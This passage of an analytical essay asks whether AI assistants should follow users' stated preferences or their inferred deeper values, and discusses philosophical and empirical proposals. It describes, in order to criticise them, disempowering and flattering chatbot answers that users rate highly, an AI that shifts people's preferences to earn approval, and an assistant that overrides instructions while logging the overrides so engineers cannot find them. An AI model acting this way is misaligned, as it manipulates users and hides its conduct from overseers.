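The pattern changed when there were signs that users had made a judgement or acted in a way that wasn't true to them. In the December sample, some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude drafted, then told Claude "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. In the rated conversations, such cases had a much lower share of thumbs-up than average. But when users had apparently come to believe something false, the share was still above average. Most such users in the December sample showed no regret and kept believing it.

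These results suggest that approval drops once people notice a problem, and that it can stay high if they don't. But the low ratings partly reflect the method. The researchers often identified those cases by the user's regret, and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. Users who regretted it but never came back to say so are missing from those cases. The comparison also can't show that users preferred these conversations to better ones, since nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

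Some of the approval may have been well founded. A patient who follows her doctor's advice gives the doctor considerable power over her, and she is usually right to. Some people may likewise have wanted to hand a decision to Claude, got good advice and been glad of it. Sharma and colleagues accept that their findings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer. Approval differed from benefit most clearly in the conversations about conspiracies, where users thanked Claude for opening their eyes and then ended relationships or lost money because of what they believed.

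If Anthropic trained a model directly on these thumbs ratings, such conversations could become more common. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, sampled up to 32 answers to each and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made little difference to how often the chosen answer was disempowering. The reward model didn't have the strong preference for disempowering answers that the thumbs ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably avoid them either. An answer that settled a moral question for the user could still outscore one that asked what the user cared about.

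## Proposals for optimising values rather than preferences

An AI that asks a user what she cares about still has to turn her answer into something it can act on, and researchers have proposed several ways to do this. An older approach, from moral philosophy, is to work out what she would want if she knew more, which doesn't require her to answer.

### What a better-informed self would want

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton described a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagined a second version of him, Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and situation and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, and in Railton's view this makes clear fluids good for Lonnie, even if he craves something else.

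The procedure starts with a person's actual desires and temperament, adds information and removes errors. The last step is to work out what the improved person would want for the actual one. Michael Smith, who gave a similar account of reasons for action in the 1990s, used Watson's squash player to explain why that step matters. A calm, fully rational version of the losing player would cross the court and shake hands. But if the actual player got that close, he might hit his opponent, so his rational self would advise him to leave.

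The woman with the assistant has a milder form of the same problem. Her better-informed self might ring the friend at once, knowing the friend would be glad to hear from her. But that self also knows how tired the actual woman is, and might advise her to send a message tonight and ring on Sunday.

Smith expected all fully rational people to come to want the same things for anyone in a given situation. In Railton's account, the advice can vary with the person. Both accounts require each person to have one improved self, or at least improved selves who agree. If Byrnes is right about reflection, the woman could have several improved selves who might give her different advice.

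Someone also has to decide what counts as an improvement. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this objection to economists' "laundered" preferences, which are preferences with the biases removed. They argue that deciding what "full information" includes requires a view about how people should live. If the woman vividly imagines being eighty with nobody to ring, she will want to phone, as almost anyone would. If she vividly imagines every dull call she has ever sat through, she might not. A designer who includes only one of these scenes largely settles what she will want.

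The objection is weaker when the mistake is plainly factual. If she doesn't ring her friend because she thinks the friend is abroad, but the friend came home yesterday, an assistant can correct her without a theory of the good life. Lonnie's case is persuasive for the same reason, since nobody doubts that he wants to feel better.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied the same idea to all of humanity. It proposed that a very powerful AI would work out what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if they had spent longer growing up together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. It would also extrapolate and interpret people's wishes in the way they wish it to.

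The proposal is meant to stop the builders from imposing their own values. According to *What I Think, If Not Why*, a post about this kind of AI, the AI would combine the settled views that people across the species might reach on reflection and adopt whatever had the most coherent support, rather than have the builders' values entered directly. The author dislikes paternalism, and recalls that the most painful experiences of their life came from people who thought they knew better.

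The builders still choose the conditions. Thinking faster sounds harmless, but having grown up "farther together" is more contentious because it favours agreement over independence. A woman who left a strict religious community at eighteen may not care what she would wish for if she had grown up closer to it.

People's extrapolated wishes may also fail to agree. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting well and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a huge random board in the Game of Life could die out completely. If the hunter-gatherer learned enough, he might come to share the scientist's curiosity. It would then be unclear whether the AI was serving his wishes or those of someone it had invented.

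An online discussion, *CEV*, explains why more extrapolation could make agreement harder. People think much more alike about what is close and concrete than about what is distant and abstract, and "the people we wished we were" is extremely abstract. One suggestion in the discussion is to find what humanity's wishes have in common before extrapolating, rather than after.

The result can depend on whether an AI first extrapolates what each person would want on reflection or first looks for wishes that people already share. Suppose two sisters both want their late mother's house looked after, but on reflection one would want to sell it and the other would want to live in it. If the AI extrapolates first, it finds no shared wish to act on. If it starts from their shared wish, it can at least consider what looking after a house well would involve, and mend the roof. However, it may then act on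 a wish that neither sister would keep.

Nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation in either order. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, add that the proposal treats people as black boxes whose wishes the AI must simulate. If such an AI reported that humanity would want some sweeping change after enough reflection, people could not check whether this was true. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman prefer to ask people what matters to them and write down the answers.

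### Interviews and values cards

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are "not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend may want it to be open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because the person cherishes the intimacy, whereas being open is just a practical requirement.

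They therefore ask people what they pay attention to when they choose, and keep the items that people regard as part of living well. A value is a set of these items that someone uses together in a certain kind of situation. This is much more specific than a word like "honesty". One person who values honesty may attend to how strong her evidence is, another to how the listener might misunderstand him, and a third to whether the words feel true to who she is.

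In a 2023 trial, a chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three situations and said what ChatGPT should consider in its response. The situations were a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and a user asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

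Many people answer such questions with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot then asks what good thing the rule protects, when they last lived by it, or what someone they admire would pay attention to. It writes the result on a *values card*, which the participant can correct. Ninety-seven percent of participants reached the point of getting a card.

One participant began by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. Under her card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should "help the user adhere to their religious beliefs" and attend to four things: situations in which those beliefs guide the user's decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing that come with following religious principles, actions consistent with the beliefs, and the consequences of not following them.

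### The moral graph

An AI with a collection of cards still needs a way to choose which one to use. Klingefjord and colleagues ask which of two values is wiser in a given context, rather than holding a vote, which would favour whatever most people already think. By their definition, a person considers a new value wiser if, having learned to choose by it, she no longer needs the old one. The new value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against something else that matters.

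To make these judgements, participants read short stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moved from one value to the other, and said whether that person had become wiser. In the homework case, a parent who wanted to instil discipline realises that the point was to give the child a sense of achievement, and that curiosity does this better. If most participants said the parent had become wiser, the graph gained an arrow from discipline to curiosity.

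To find the winners, the method uses PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if many arrows point to it, and an arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that itself scores highly. Suppose participants judge *A* wiser than each of *P*, *Q* and *R*, and judge *D* wiser than *A*. There are no other arrows. If *P*, *Q* and *R* each score *b*, then with the usual setting of 0.85 for how much of a score an arrow passes on:

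Score of *A* = *b* + 0.85 × 3*b* = 3.55*b*

Score of *D* = *b* + 0.85 × 3.55*b* ≈ 4.02*b*

*D* wins with one arrow against three for *A*. In a simple count of arrows, *A* would have won.

This lets the graph reflect knowledge that few people have. The trial included 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more judgements came in, while its position by direct votes slipped slightly. But this is one value, from about 13 conversations. The example with *D* also shows a risk that the whole ranking can depend on a single arrow at the top, and therefore on how well GPT-4 wrote one story.

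The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the judgements formed only one small loop. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had a fair position. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people, in which participants voted on one another's statements about how a chatbot should behave. The moral graph did better on every question they report about legitimacy.

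These results show that people liked the process, but they don't show that the graph contains wiser values. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe the 89% as people endorsing the winning value ahead of their own, but people can think a process was fair and still prefer their own value. The stories were also written to make each change look like progress. A fair test would show other participants the story in reverse, with a parent who discovers that curiosity fades and discipline lasts. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have swayed participants to an unknown extent.

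Participants were about equally likely to pick a card for their situation whether it came from that situation (38.2%) or a different one (38.3%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new cases, but it could also mean that the cards are too general to distinguish between situations. The team had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the trial can't show which cards would make an AI behave better.

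### Whether an interview can reach a denied value

An interview can probably reveal values that a person has never put into words. Suppose the woman with the assistant has told it that she doesn't care for company. The chatbot could ask her about an evening she was glad of and what she noticed at the time, rather than argue with her. She might describe her friend laughing at a story nobody else would understand. She could then recognise a value on the card that she wouldn't have listed if asked directly.

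The method records a value only when the person accepts the card, so a value she rejects goes unrecorded. Tests that depend on approval have the same weakness. The interview behind the "Religious Adherence" card is a possible example. The participant said that in college, when she was already a Christian, she once thought she was pregnant, and that she would have had an abortion. She remembered being scared and worried. Deciding her own future may have mattered to her then and may still matter now. Or she may have changed, as she says, or she may just have been frightened. She described the episode in response to the interview questions, but nothing on the card reflects it, and she would probably have rejected a card that did.

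An interview can also make the opposite mistake of recording a value the person doesn't hold. This participant approved her card on condition that it applied only to Christians, because she believed that encouraging anyone in another religion would be encouraging a lie. The chatbot replied that the card would guide only ChatGPT's conversations with her, although the moral graph pools everyone's cards into a single target. She agreed again, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for her value but left the condition off the card.

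When two people's cards seemed to express the same value, the method merged them, and 95% of participants said that the merged card represented them well. The matches may have been good, but the experiment with the reversed moral statements showed that acceptance is weak evidence of this. Giving some participants a stranger's card would show how many people accept any plausible card.

### Preferences as evidence of values

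Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that preferences are the wrong target, but for a broader reason. People form a preference by applying richer ideas, such as whether a film is funny or a friend has been honest, and deciding how much each matters at the moment. Because preferences are a product of values, an AI can use them as evidence of those values.

They suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person *evaluates* the options by each of her values, *commensurates* the results (weighs them against each other as far as she can), and then *decides*. The table applies this to the woman's evenings with invented scores. On a tired evening, rest has a weight of 0.8 and friendship 0.2. On a free evening, rest has 0.4 and friendship 0.6.

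| Option | Friendship | Rest | Total when tired | Total when free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video feed | 0 | 5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Phone call | 6 | 2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Friend comes round to watch a film | 5 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

She prefers the feed when she is tired and the call when she is free, although she values the same things on both kinds of evening. An AI that learned "feed over call" from eight tired evenings would wrongly expect her to prefer the feed on holidays. It also couldn't judge the film, which she has never tried and which is the best option on both kinds of evening. An AI that had learned what she weighs when she chooses could suggest the film.

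The record of her evenings doesn't contain these scores, and many other sets of scores would fit it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may reveal too little. They hope language models can help, because the models have learned from text how people use words such as "helpful" or "restful".

The totals in the table are a utility function whose weights depend on how tired she is, as an economist could point out. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that some values can't be weighed like this at all. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where they will probably be poor and moving to a country where they would be comfortable but have no political freedom. They may think neither option is better and still not regard them as equally good. A single number for each option can't represent that, and an AI that used one would give a confident answer to a question the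 person hasn't been able to settle.

Preferences also change. If they change because someone learns a fact, an AI can aim for what she would want once informed. But a person who takes up the violin or moves to a farm may come to want different things without having been mistaken before. Her earlier and later preferences then conflict, and it is not obvious which the AI should follow.

### Norms for an assistant

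Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI follow norms suited to its job, and that a general assistant act as a good assistant would. Such an assistant doesn't pretend to be certain about what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person think and leaves the decision to her. It understands that her values can matter more than her latest request, lets those values develop without steering them, and won't help her harm other people.

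They argue that developers already do some of this without describing it that way. When people rate a chatbot's answers for a company, they usually apply standards for a role, judging whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than saying what they would like for themselves.

Norms for a role are easier to write down than a person's extrapolated wishes, and people have long experience of judging assistants. But assistants include butlers, coaches and night nurses, who would treat a tired woman with a phone in her hand quite differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society has to negotiate which norms apply. An AI assistant must still learn what each user wants and values in order to respect those values. Norms can set how cautious it should be with its guesses about them, but can't make those guesses more accurate.

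### Thick models of value

Philosophers call a concept *thick* if it both describes and evaluates something, like "cruel" or "generous", and *thin* if it only evaluates, like "good" or "preferable". Edelman and colleagues argue that AI systems, and the companies and markets around them, need *thick models of value*, which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to the other things she cares about.

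They argue that preferences mix values with everything else that affects a choice. A man who puts his career before his family looks the same in the data whether he is ambitious or under pressure from his father. Values written as plain text can be too vague to determine what an AI should do. A chatbot instructed to be helpful, for example, could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas behind the questions.

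They describe four ways to add structure, and a system can combine them. It can restrict what counts as a value, for example to things that are part of living well. This rules out getting rich, because money is only a means to other things. It can require that a value has guided or justified something the person did in a real situation. It can check that a consideration holds up across many settings, as honesty tends to. And it can accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, as the moral graph does.

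The feed would probably fail the restriction to living well unless the woman could say what it adds to her life. Solitude and friendship could both pass. An assistant built this way might ask her what she wants the quiet for. Edelman and colleagues imagine a similar exchange, in which an assistant asks a user interested in health whether he means a long life or the pleasure of moving about.

The argument for thick models is more developed than the evidence for them. Edelman and colleagues describe the models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, and their most detailed example is the moral graph. Klingefjord, Lowe, Edelman and Zhi-Xuan are among the paper's main contributors, so it combines their earlier proposals rather than testing them independently.

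Smart and colleagues make a similar criticism from outside this group. Of the papers in their 2026 review, 90% treated values as measurable, 87% relied on maximising some kind of utility, and 91% didn't say whose values they meant. They judged that only 3% described values thickly, though their readers agreed on that question just 52.8% of the time. The sample also leans towards preferences, because they drew it from papers that cite four well-known works, three of which are about training AI on human preferences or feedback.

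Smart and colleagues recommend that the field learn from anthropology, where researchers study values as part of a particular way of life, but they don't offer a procedure of their own. They cite the anthropologist David Graeber, for whom value is how people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in a form that others recognise. "Quiet evenings alone" could mean independence among the woman's colleagues and loneliness in her mother's village. An assistant that knew only the phrase would miss this difference, and the paper doesn't explain how it could find out.

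### The case for staying with preferences

Defenders of preferences can answer that preferences are at least measurable. Anyone can count how often an AI correctly predicts someone's next choice, as researchers did in the lottery experiment. A values card has no comparable test. The interviewer treats the person's acceptance of the card as success, and if an AI follows the card badly, people can keep disagreeing about what it meant.

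They can also say that "values" let designers bring in their own. In the moral graph, for example, the designers classed "abortion is murder" as a slogan and looked for a value behind it, but the woman who said it may have considered it the most important moral truth in the conversation. Counting her vote against abortion would at least have recorded her position as she stated it. The winning religious value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the user's own relationship with her faith and her conscience. That is a liberal view of religion, and a participant who thinks there is only one way to God has reason to question how it won.

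Edelman and colleagues reply that measuring preferences also takes a theory of value, because there are infinitely many pairs of options a person could be asked to compare and somebody has to pick a few. To find out whether a man values integrity, a researcher has to know that questions about awkward promises are relevant and questions about ice cream aren't. This is a good point, but a designer who only picks the questions has much less influence over the result than one who also decides which answers count as values and writes the stories that rank them.

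The two sides disagree less about everyday tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that preferences work well enough for buying groceries, planning a trip or getting help with maths homework, where people readily trade one consideration for another. They object to relying on preferences in systems that look after someone's affairs for years. An assistant that manages a woman's phone and calendar could fall into either category, depending on how much she delegates to it.

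### The eleventh evening

None of these authors discusses the woman, so the entries below are inferences from what they propose.

| Proposal | What the assistant would need | What it might do on the eleventh evening | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-informed self | A prediction of what she would advise herself | Suggest a message now and a call on Sunday | The designer decides what "informed" includes |
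| Coherent extrapolated volition | The extrapolated wishes of humanity | Probably leave the evening to her | Nobody can compute the answer or check it |
| Values card | Her account of evenings she was glad of | Look for something that fits the card | The card leaves out what she denies, or includes what she merely went along with |
| Moral graph | Other people's views on which value is wiser for someone tired and alone | Favour the winning value, perhaps keeping in touch over withdrawing | What is wise for most people may not suit her |
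| Norms for an assistant | Her request, her record and an agreed standard of good assistance | Hold her calls as she asked, and mention that her best evenings followed phone calls | The standard may suit a butler when she needs a coach |
| Thick model of value | A record of why solitude and friendship matter to her | Ask what the quiet is for | Hardly anyone has built one |
| Preferences, for this evening only | Her ranking of the options | Ask her at nine what she would like, and do it | It may catch a momentary want |

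Several of these proposals would have the assistant ask her a question, and her answer may depend on the wording. If it asks "What would you like to do?" at nine o'clock, she is likely to say "watch something". If it asks what the quiet is for, she might say that her office is loud and by evening she can't bear another voice. That is a reason not to ring her friend tonight, but also a reason to avoid the feed, which is full of voices. The assistant could point out the problem with the feed without claiming to know more about her than she has said.

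## When an AI's reading of a person conflicts with what the person says

Suppose that after a year of evenings with the woman, the assistant has good evidence that she values her friend's company, but she still says she doesn't care for company and wants her calls held. Whether the assistant is right about her is a separate question from whether it may ring the friend anyway. A dentist can be right that a patient values his teeth and still need the patient's consent to drill.

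Someone can also be wrong about another person and still act permissibly. A passer-by who pulls a stranger back from the kerb because a lorry seems to be coming has done nothing wrong, even if the lorry then turns down another road. There was no time to ask, and the stranger lost only a second.

Whether an AI may act on its reading of a person depends on the action as well as on what the AI knows. The assistant needs very little evidence to mention that the woman's best evenings followed phone calls, since she can ignore the remark. It needs more to move the video app off her home screen. Even certainty about her values might not justify calling the friend and pretending that she had asked it to.

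### Berlin and the "real" self

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the classic warning against treating the two questions as one. *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), first delivered as a lecture in 1958, distinguishes negative liberty, the absence of interference by other people, from positive liberty, being in control of one's own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* illustrates the difference with a smoker who drives across town to reach the tobacconist before it closes, although he will probably miss a train he badly wants to catch. He has negative liberty because nobody is interfering with him, but he lacks positive liberty because a craving he would rather be rid of controls where he goes.

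Berlin thought positive liberty was easy to abuse. People who care about self-mastery tend to divide a person into a higher self that reasons and a lower self that has impulses. Someone else, such as a party or a state, may then claim to know what the higher self wants, and describe whatever it forces on people as their own real wish. TheCollector's *Isaiah Berlin’s Two Concepts of Liberty* quotes his summary of the result, in which an educated elite may "exercise compulsion to rationalise the irrational section of society".

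He accepted that it can sometimes be right to coerce people for their own good. He objected to the further claim that their real selves have agreed to it, so it isn't coercion at all. Someone who makes this claim sees no need to give the justification that coercion requires.

An AI could make the same move in its record-keeping. Suppose the assistant calls the friend on thirty evenings against the woman's instructions, and it counts an evening as good if it served her values. It would log thirty evenings on which it did what she really wanted, and record her complaints as mistakes about what she wants. An engineer who searched the log for overridden instructions would find none.

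Berlin warns about who gets to speak for the higher self. This doesn't undermine the smoker's complaint, because the smoker himself distinguishes his craving from what he wants to live by. In the woman's case, the assistant would be making that distinction for her and applying it to something she says she means.

### The rational agent inside

Economists have had a similar argument about mistakes. They traditionally assumed that people have stable preferences that don't depend on context, and that satisfying those preferences makes people better off. When experiments showed that choices often do depend on context, many behavioural economists treated the context-dependent choices as errors and tried to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach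 assumes a rational agent inside each person, trapped behind a layer of psychology that distorts its wishes.

"Preference purification and the inner rational agent" discusses a man called Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front. An economist who says that the display led Joe astray must be able to say which he would have taken otherwise. The paper therefore imagines a version of Joe with unlimited information, attention and self-control, and asks what he would prefer. Neither logic nor the facts about cake and fruit settle this. His appetite may still respond to whatever he sees first, and he makes no error of reasoning by following it. Removing Joe's mistakes doesn't necessarily reveal a ranking that he already had.

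The same doubt applies to the reflective self that Kleinberg and colleagues treated as the real user, and to the idealised desires that some philosophers propose as a target. If the woman wants company when she sees a photograph of her friend and solitude when she sees her inbox, perfect reasoning might not change either reaction.

The criticism is weaker when the question is one of plain fact. If a couple misread the interest rate on a mortgage, we can call that a mistake without assuming an inner agent. The criticism is strongest when the facts are clear and the person still has conflicting desires, as the woman does on many evenings.

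Beck (2023) argues in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* that preference purification does not require the inner agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can use structural rationality to judge a person's preferences without claiming that a better reasoner is hidden inside them. Similarly, a proofreader can see that "the dogs barks" is wrong without believing that a hidden author wrote it correctly.

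But inconsistent preferences can be corrected in more than one way, just as "the dog bark" can become "the dog barks" or "the dogs bark". If the woman prefers solitude to a call, a call to the feed and the feed to solitude, she could make her preferences coherent by giving up any one of the three. Until she decides, there may be no fact about which coherent set is hers, so an AI that picked one would be making the decision for her. Infante and colleagues conclude that policy should make it easier for people to choose, instead of trying to satisfy purified preferences.

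### Bernheim and Rangel's answer

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had already proposed a way to judge welfare without hidden preferences, in a paper of 2009. They keep people's choices as the standard but record the circumstances of each one, such as the time of day or which dish is at the front. An option *x* is unambiguously better than *y* for someone if she never chooses *y* when *x* is also available, whatever the circumstances. In symbols, with *C*(*X*, *d*) for what she chooses from a set of options *X* in circumstances *d*:

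*x* is better than *y* if *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*) for any *d* and any *X* that contains both

Suppose the woman picks the feed over a call when she is tired, but picks a call over the feed when she plans her week on Saturday morning. At both times, she would rather have her friend round for a film than watch the feed. Because she prefers the film both times, it is better for her than the feed by this standard, and the assistant can say so without a theory of who she really is. The standard does not rank the feed and the call, so the assistant has no basis for overruling her about them.

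The more a person's choices vary, the fewer options this standard can rank. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an economist to discard some choices if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left and step into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out is not evidence that these visitors want to be hit by a car.

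Deciding which choices to discard could bring back the idea of the inner agent. In a 2004 paper on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel treated drug use triggered by environmental cues as often a mistake, and critics can ask by whose standard. Bernheim later took a narrower approach, deferring to people's judgements about outcomes they care about for their own sake and correcting only their judgements about which options lead to those outcomes.

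The assistant can use this distinction to decide which of the woman's statements to challenge. "She wouldn't want to hear from me" is a belief about what would happen if the woman rang her friend, and the assistant could challenge it with evidence that the friend has tried to call three times. "I don't care for company" is about what matters to her, so under Bernheim's rule the assistant has to accept it. The rule protects her from an assistant that misreads her, but it also prevents the assistant from acting on a value she sincerely denies, however good its evidence.

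### Being glad afterwards

Some people are later grateful for interference they resisted. In a 1972 essay on paternalism, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will eventually see the sense in them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend arranging choices so that people tend to choose what leaves them better off, "as judged by themselves". On this view the person makes the final judgment, which Berlin's rulers never allowed. The same view could also justify acting on a value that the person denies having. For example, a widower who tells everyone to leave him alone may be glad a year later that his sister kept visiting.

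Later approval counts for much less if the interference produced it. A cult recruit may be glad that someone cut him off from his family. In the choice blindness experiments, people came to like an option within seconds of being handed it as their own choice. The record can also overstate approval, because people who resent an assistant may stop using it and leave no opinion.

An AI that has to act tonight also can't know what the woman will think next year. It can only predict her opinion, using the same evidence from which it inferred her values. If it infers that she values friendship and then predicts that she will thank it for ringing, treating the prediction as further support would count the same evidence twice.

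A request in advance is better. The woman could tell the assistant in January that if she hasn't spoken to anyone for a week, it should ring her friend, whatever she says then. If it rang in March, it would be following her instruction rather than a theory about her. But her instructions in January and March would still conflict, and someone would have to decide which prevails.

### An AI that can make its inference come true

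An AI that manages someone's phone, calendar and news for years may not find out that it has misjudged what they want, because it can change what they want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem with a family of reward functions, *R*θ, instead of one fixed function for each person. Here θ stands for the person's present preferences, which can change in response to what the AI does. The same event can therefore be good under one θ and bad under another.

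In one of their examples, an AI can get a person interested in conspiracy theories, which he doesn't care for now but would value once he was drawn in. The figures here are invented. Ordinary posts are worth 1 a day to him whatever happens. Conspiracy posts are worth −2 a day to him as he is now, but 3 a day once a first day of them has changed him. The AI chooses what to show him for ten days.

| How the AI judges the ten days | Ordinary posts | Conspiracy posts |
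|---|---|---|
| By what he wants on each day | 10 | 25 |
| By what he wants at the end | 10 | 30 |
| By what he wanted at the start | 10 | −20 |

Suppose a man dislikes conspiracy posts on the first day but comes to love them. An AI that tries to please him day by day has a reason to change his preferences, and so does one that aims for his final approval. Judging by his original preferences prevents this, but it also prevents welcome changes. Morning runs, which he also hates at first and then comes to love, could get exactly the same scores from him over time, so no rule based only on those scores can favor the runs and reject the posts. Requiring every version of him to approve would rule out both, since he dislikes both on day one.

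Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when preferences can change. They find that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. They also show that existing alignment techniques can give a system an incentive to influence people in questionable ways. A designer can avoid some of this influence by specifying which preference changes are legitimate, but that is a value judgement the system can't learn just by watching how people turn out.

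Two assistants with opposite readings of the woman could both end up predicting her accurately. One treats her as solitary and holds her calls until the friend gives up, and after two years she has arranged her life around being alone. The other treats her as sociable and fills her calendar until she dreads an empty evening. An auditor who checked each assistant's forecasts against her latest choices would pass both.

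### Weighing confidence against error

Some invented numbers show how much evidence an override would need. Suppose that acting on the inference against the woman's instructions is worth 1 to her if the inference is correct and −4 if it is wrong, perhaps because the call embarrasses her and costs her some trust in her own phone. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant's probability of being right is *p*, then:

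Value of acting = *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4

Acting beats doing nothing only if *p* is above 0.8. At 90% confidence, it is worth 0.5.

The assistant could instead propose a trial, such as a short call on two Sundays, after which the woman decides whether to continue. Suppose that she agrees, that the trial costs 0.1 in nuisance, and that it always reveals the truth and leaves nothing behind if she stops. The assistant then never pays the 4 for being wrong:

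Value of the trial = *p* − 0.1

At 90% confidence this is 0.8, which is better than acting at once.

| Confidence | Act now | Trial first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.75 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 50% | −1.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0 |

With these figures, the trial is the best option when confidence is between 10% and 97.5%. Overconfidence also does less harm with the trial than with acting. If the assistant is right in only 75% of the cases where it claims 90% confidence, acting loses 0.25 on average, while the trial still gains 0.65.

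The analysis so far covers only whether the inference is correct. To account for permission, suppose that overruling someone does a harm of size *r*, even when the assistant is right about her. Acting is then worth 5*p* − 4 − *r*. If *r* is 0.6, the required confidence rises from 80% to 92%, and acting at 90% has an expected value of −0.1. If *r* is 1 or more, no confidence is high enough. Someone who shares Berlin's worries can therefore agree that an AI reads people very well and still refuse to let it override them. The trial avoids this harm because the woman has agreed to it.

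The advantage of the trial disappears if the trial changes her. Let *c* be the chance that, when the assistant is wrong, two Sundays of calls make her say yes anyway. She might get used to them, or not want to disappoint her friend. Judged by the values she started with, the trial is now worth:

*p* − 0.1 − 4(1 − *p*)*c*

At 90% confidence, the trial's value falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as *c* rises from 0 to 1. At *c* = 1 the trial is worse than acting at once, because it can only give one answer and running it subtracts 0.1. At 50% confidence, the trial is worse than doing nothing once *c* is above 0.2. It is also no longer fully reversible, since cancelling the Sunday calls would clear her calendar but not undo the change in her.

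The result is worse if the assistant judges the trial by her new preferences. Each woman it has changed then counts as a gain of 1 instead of a loss of 4. If the trial always produces a yes, it scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, whatever the original confidence was. The honest trial scored 0.8 at 90% confidence. An AI that chose between them by this score would prefer the trial that changes people, even if it had misread all of them.

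It would help if the woman wrote down beforehand what would make her stop, and if somebody other than the assistant asked her about it a month after the calls ended. But neither precaution would show whether she said yes because she had discovered what she already wanted or because what she wanted had changed.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The developers of the main chatbots have written rules for such conflicts. *Claude's Constitution* (21 January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. In it, Anthropic rejects both "naive instruction-following" and pleasing the user, and asks Claude to help in a way that reflects care for people's "deep interests and intentions".

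Anthropic asks Claude to read immediate requests neither too literally nor too loosely, and to consider the goal behind them. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices but need not fix them. If the user wants the bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is unwise, Claude can object but should then do it the user's way.

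Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to a person's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". It accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, and it wants Claude to care whether someone who comes for emotional support has other support too. An essay in Lawfare objects that Claude's constitution lists at least fourteen competing values "in no particular order", among them autonomy and individual wellbeing, and leaves Claude to weigh them.

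OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names five values behind the new version, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

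The revised Spec distinguishes more explicitly between inferring what a user wants and having permission to act on that inference. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or time to think. For example, it can point out that they may regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

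OpenAI allows a model comparing job offers to use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows the assumption and lets the person correct it, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The rules are stricter when the model acts on someone's behalf. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which the model has $4,000 and 24 hours to book a business trip. It must not exceed either limit, even if doing so would serve the user's interests.

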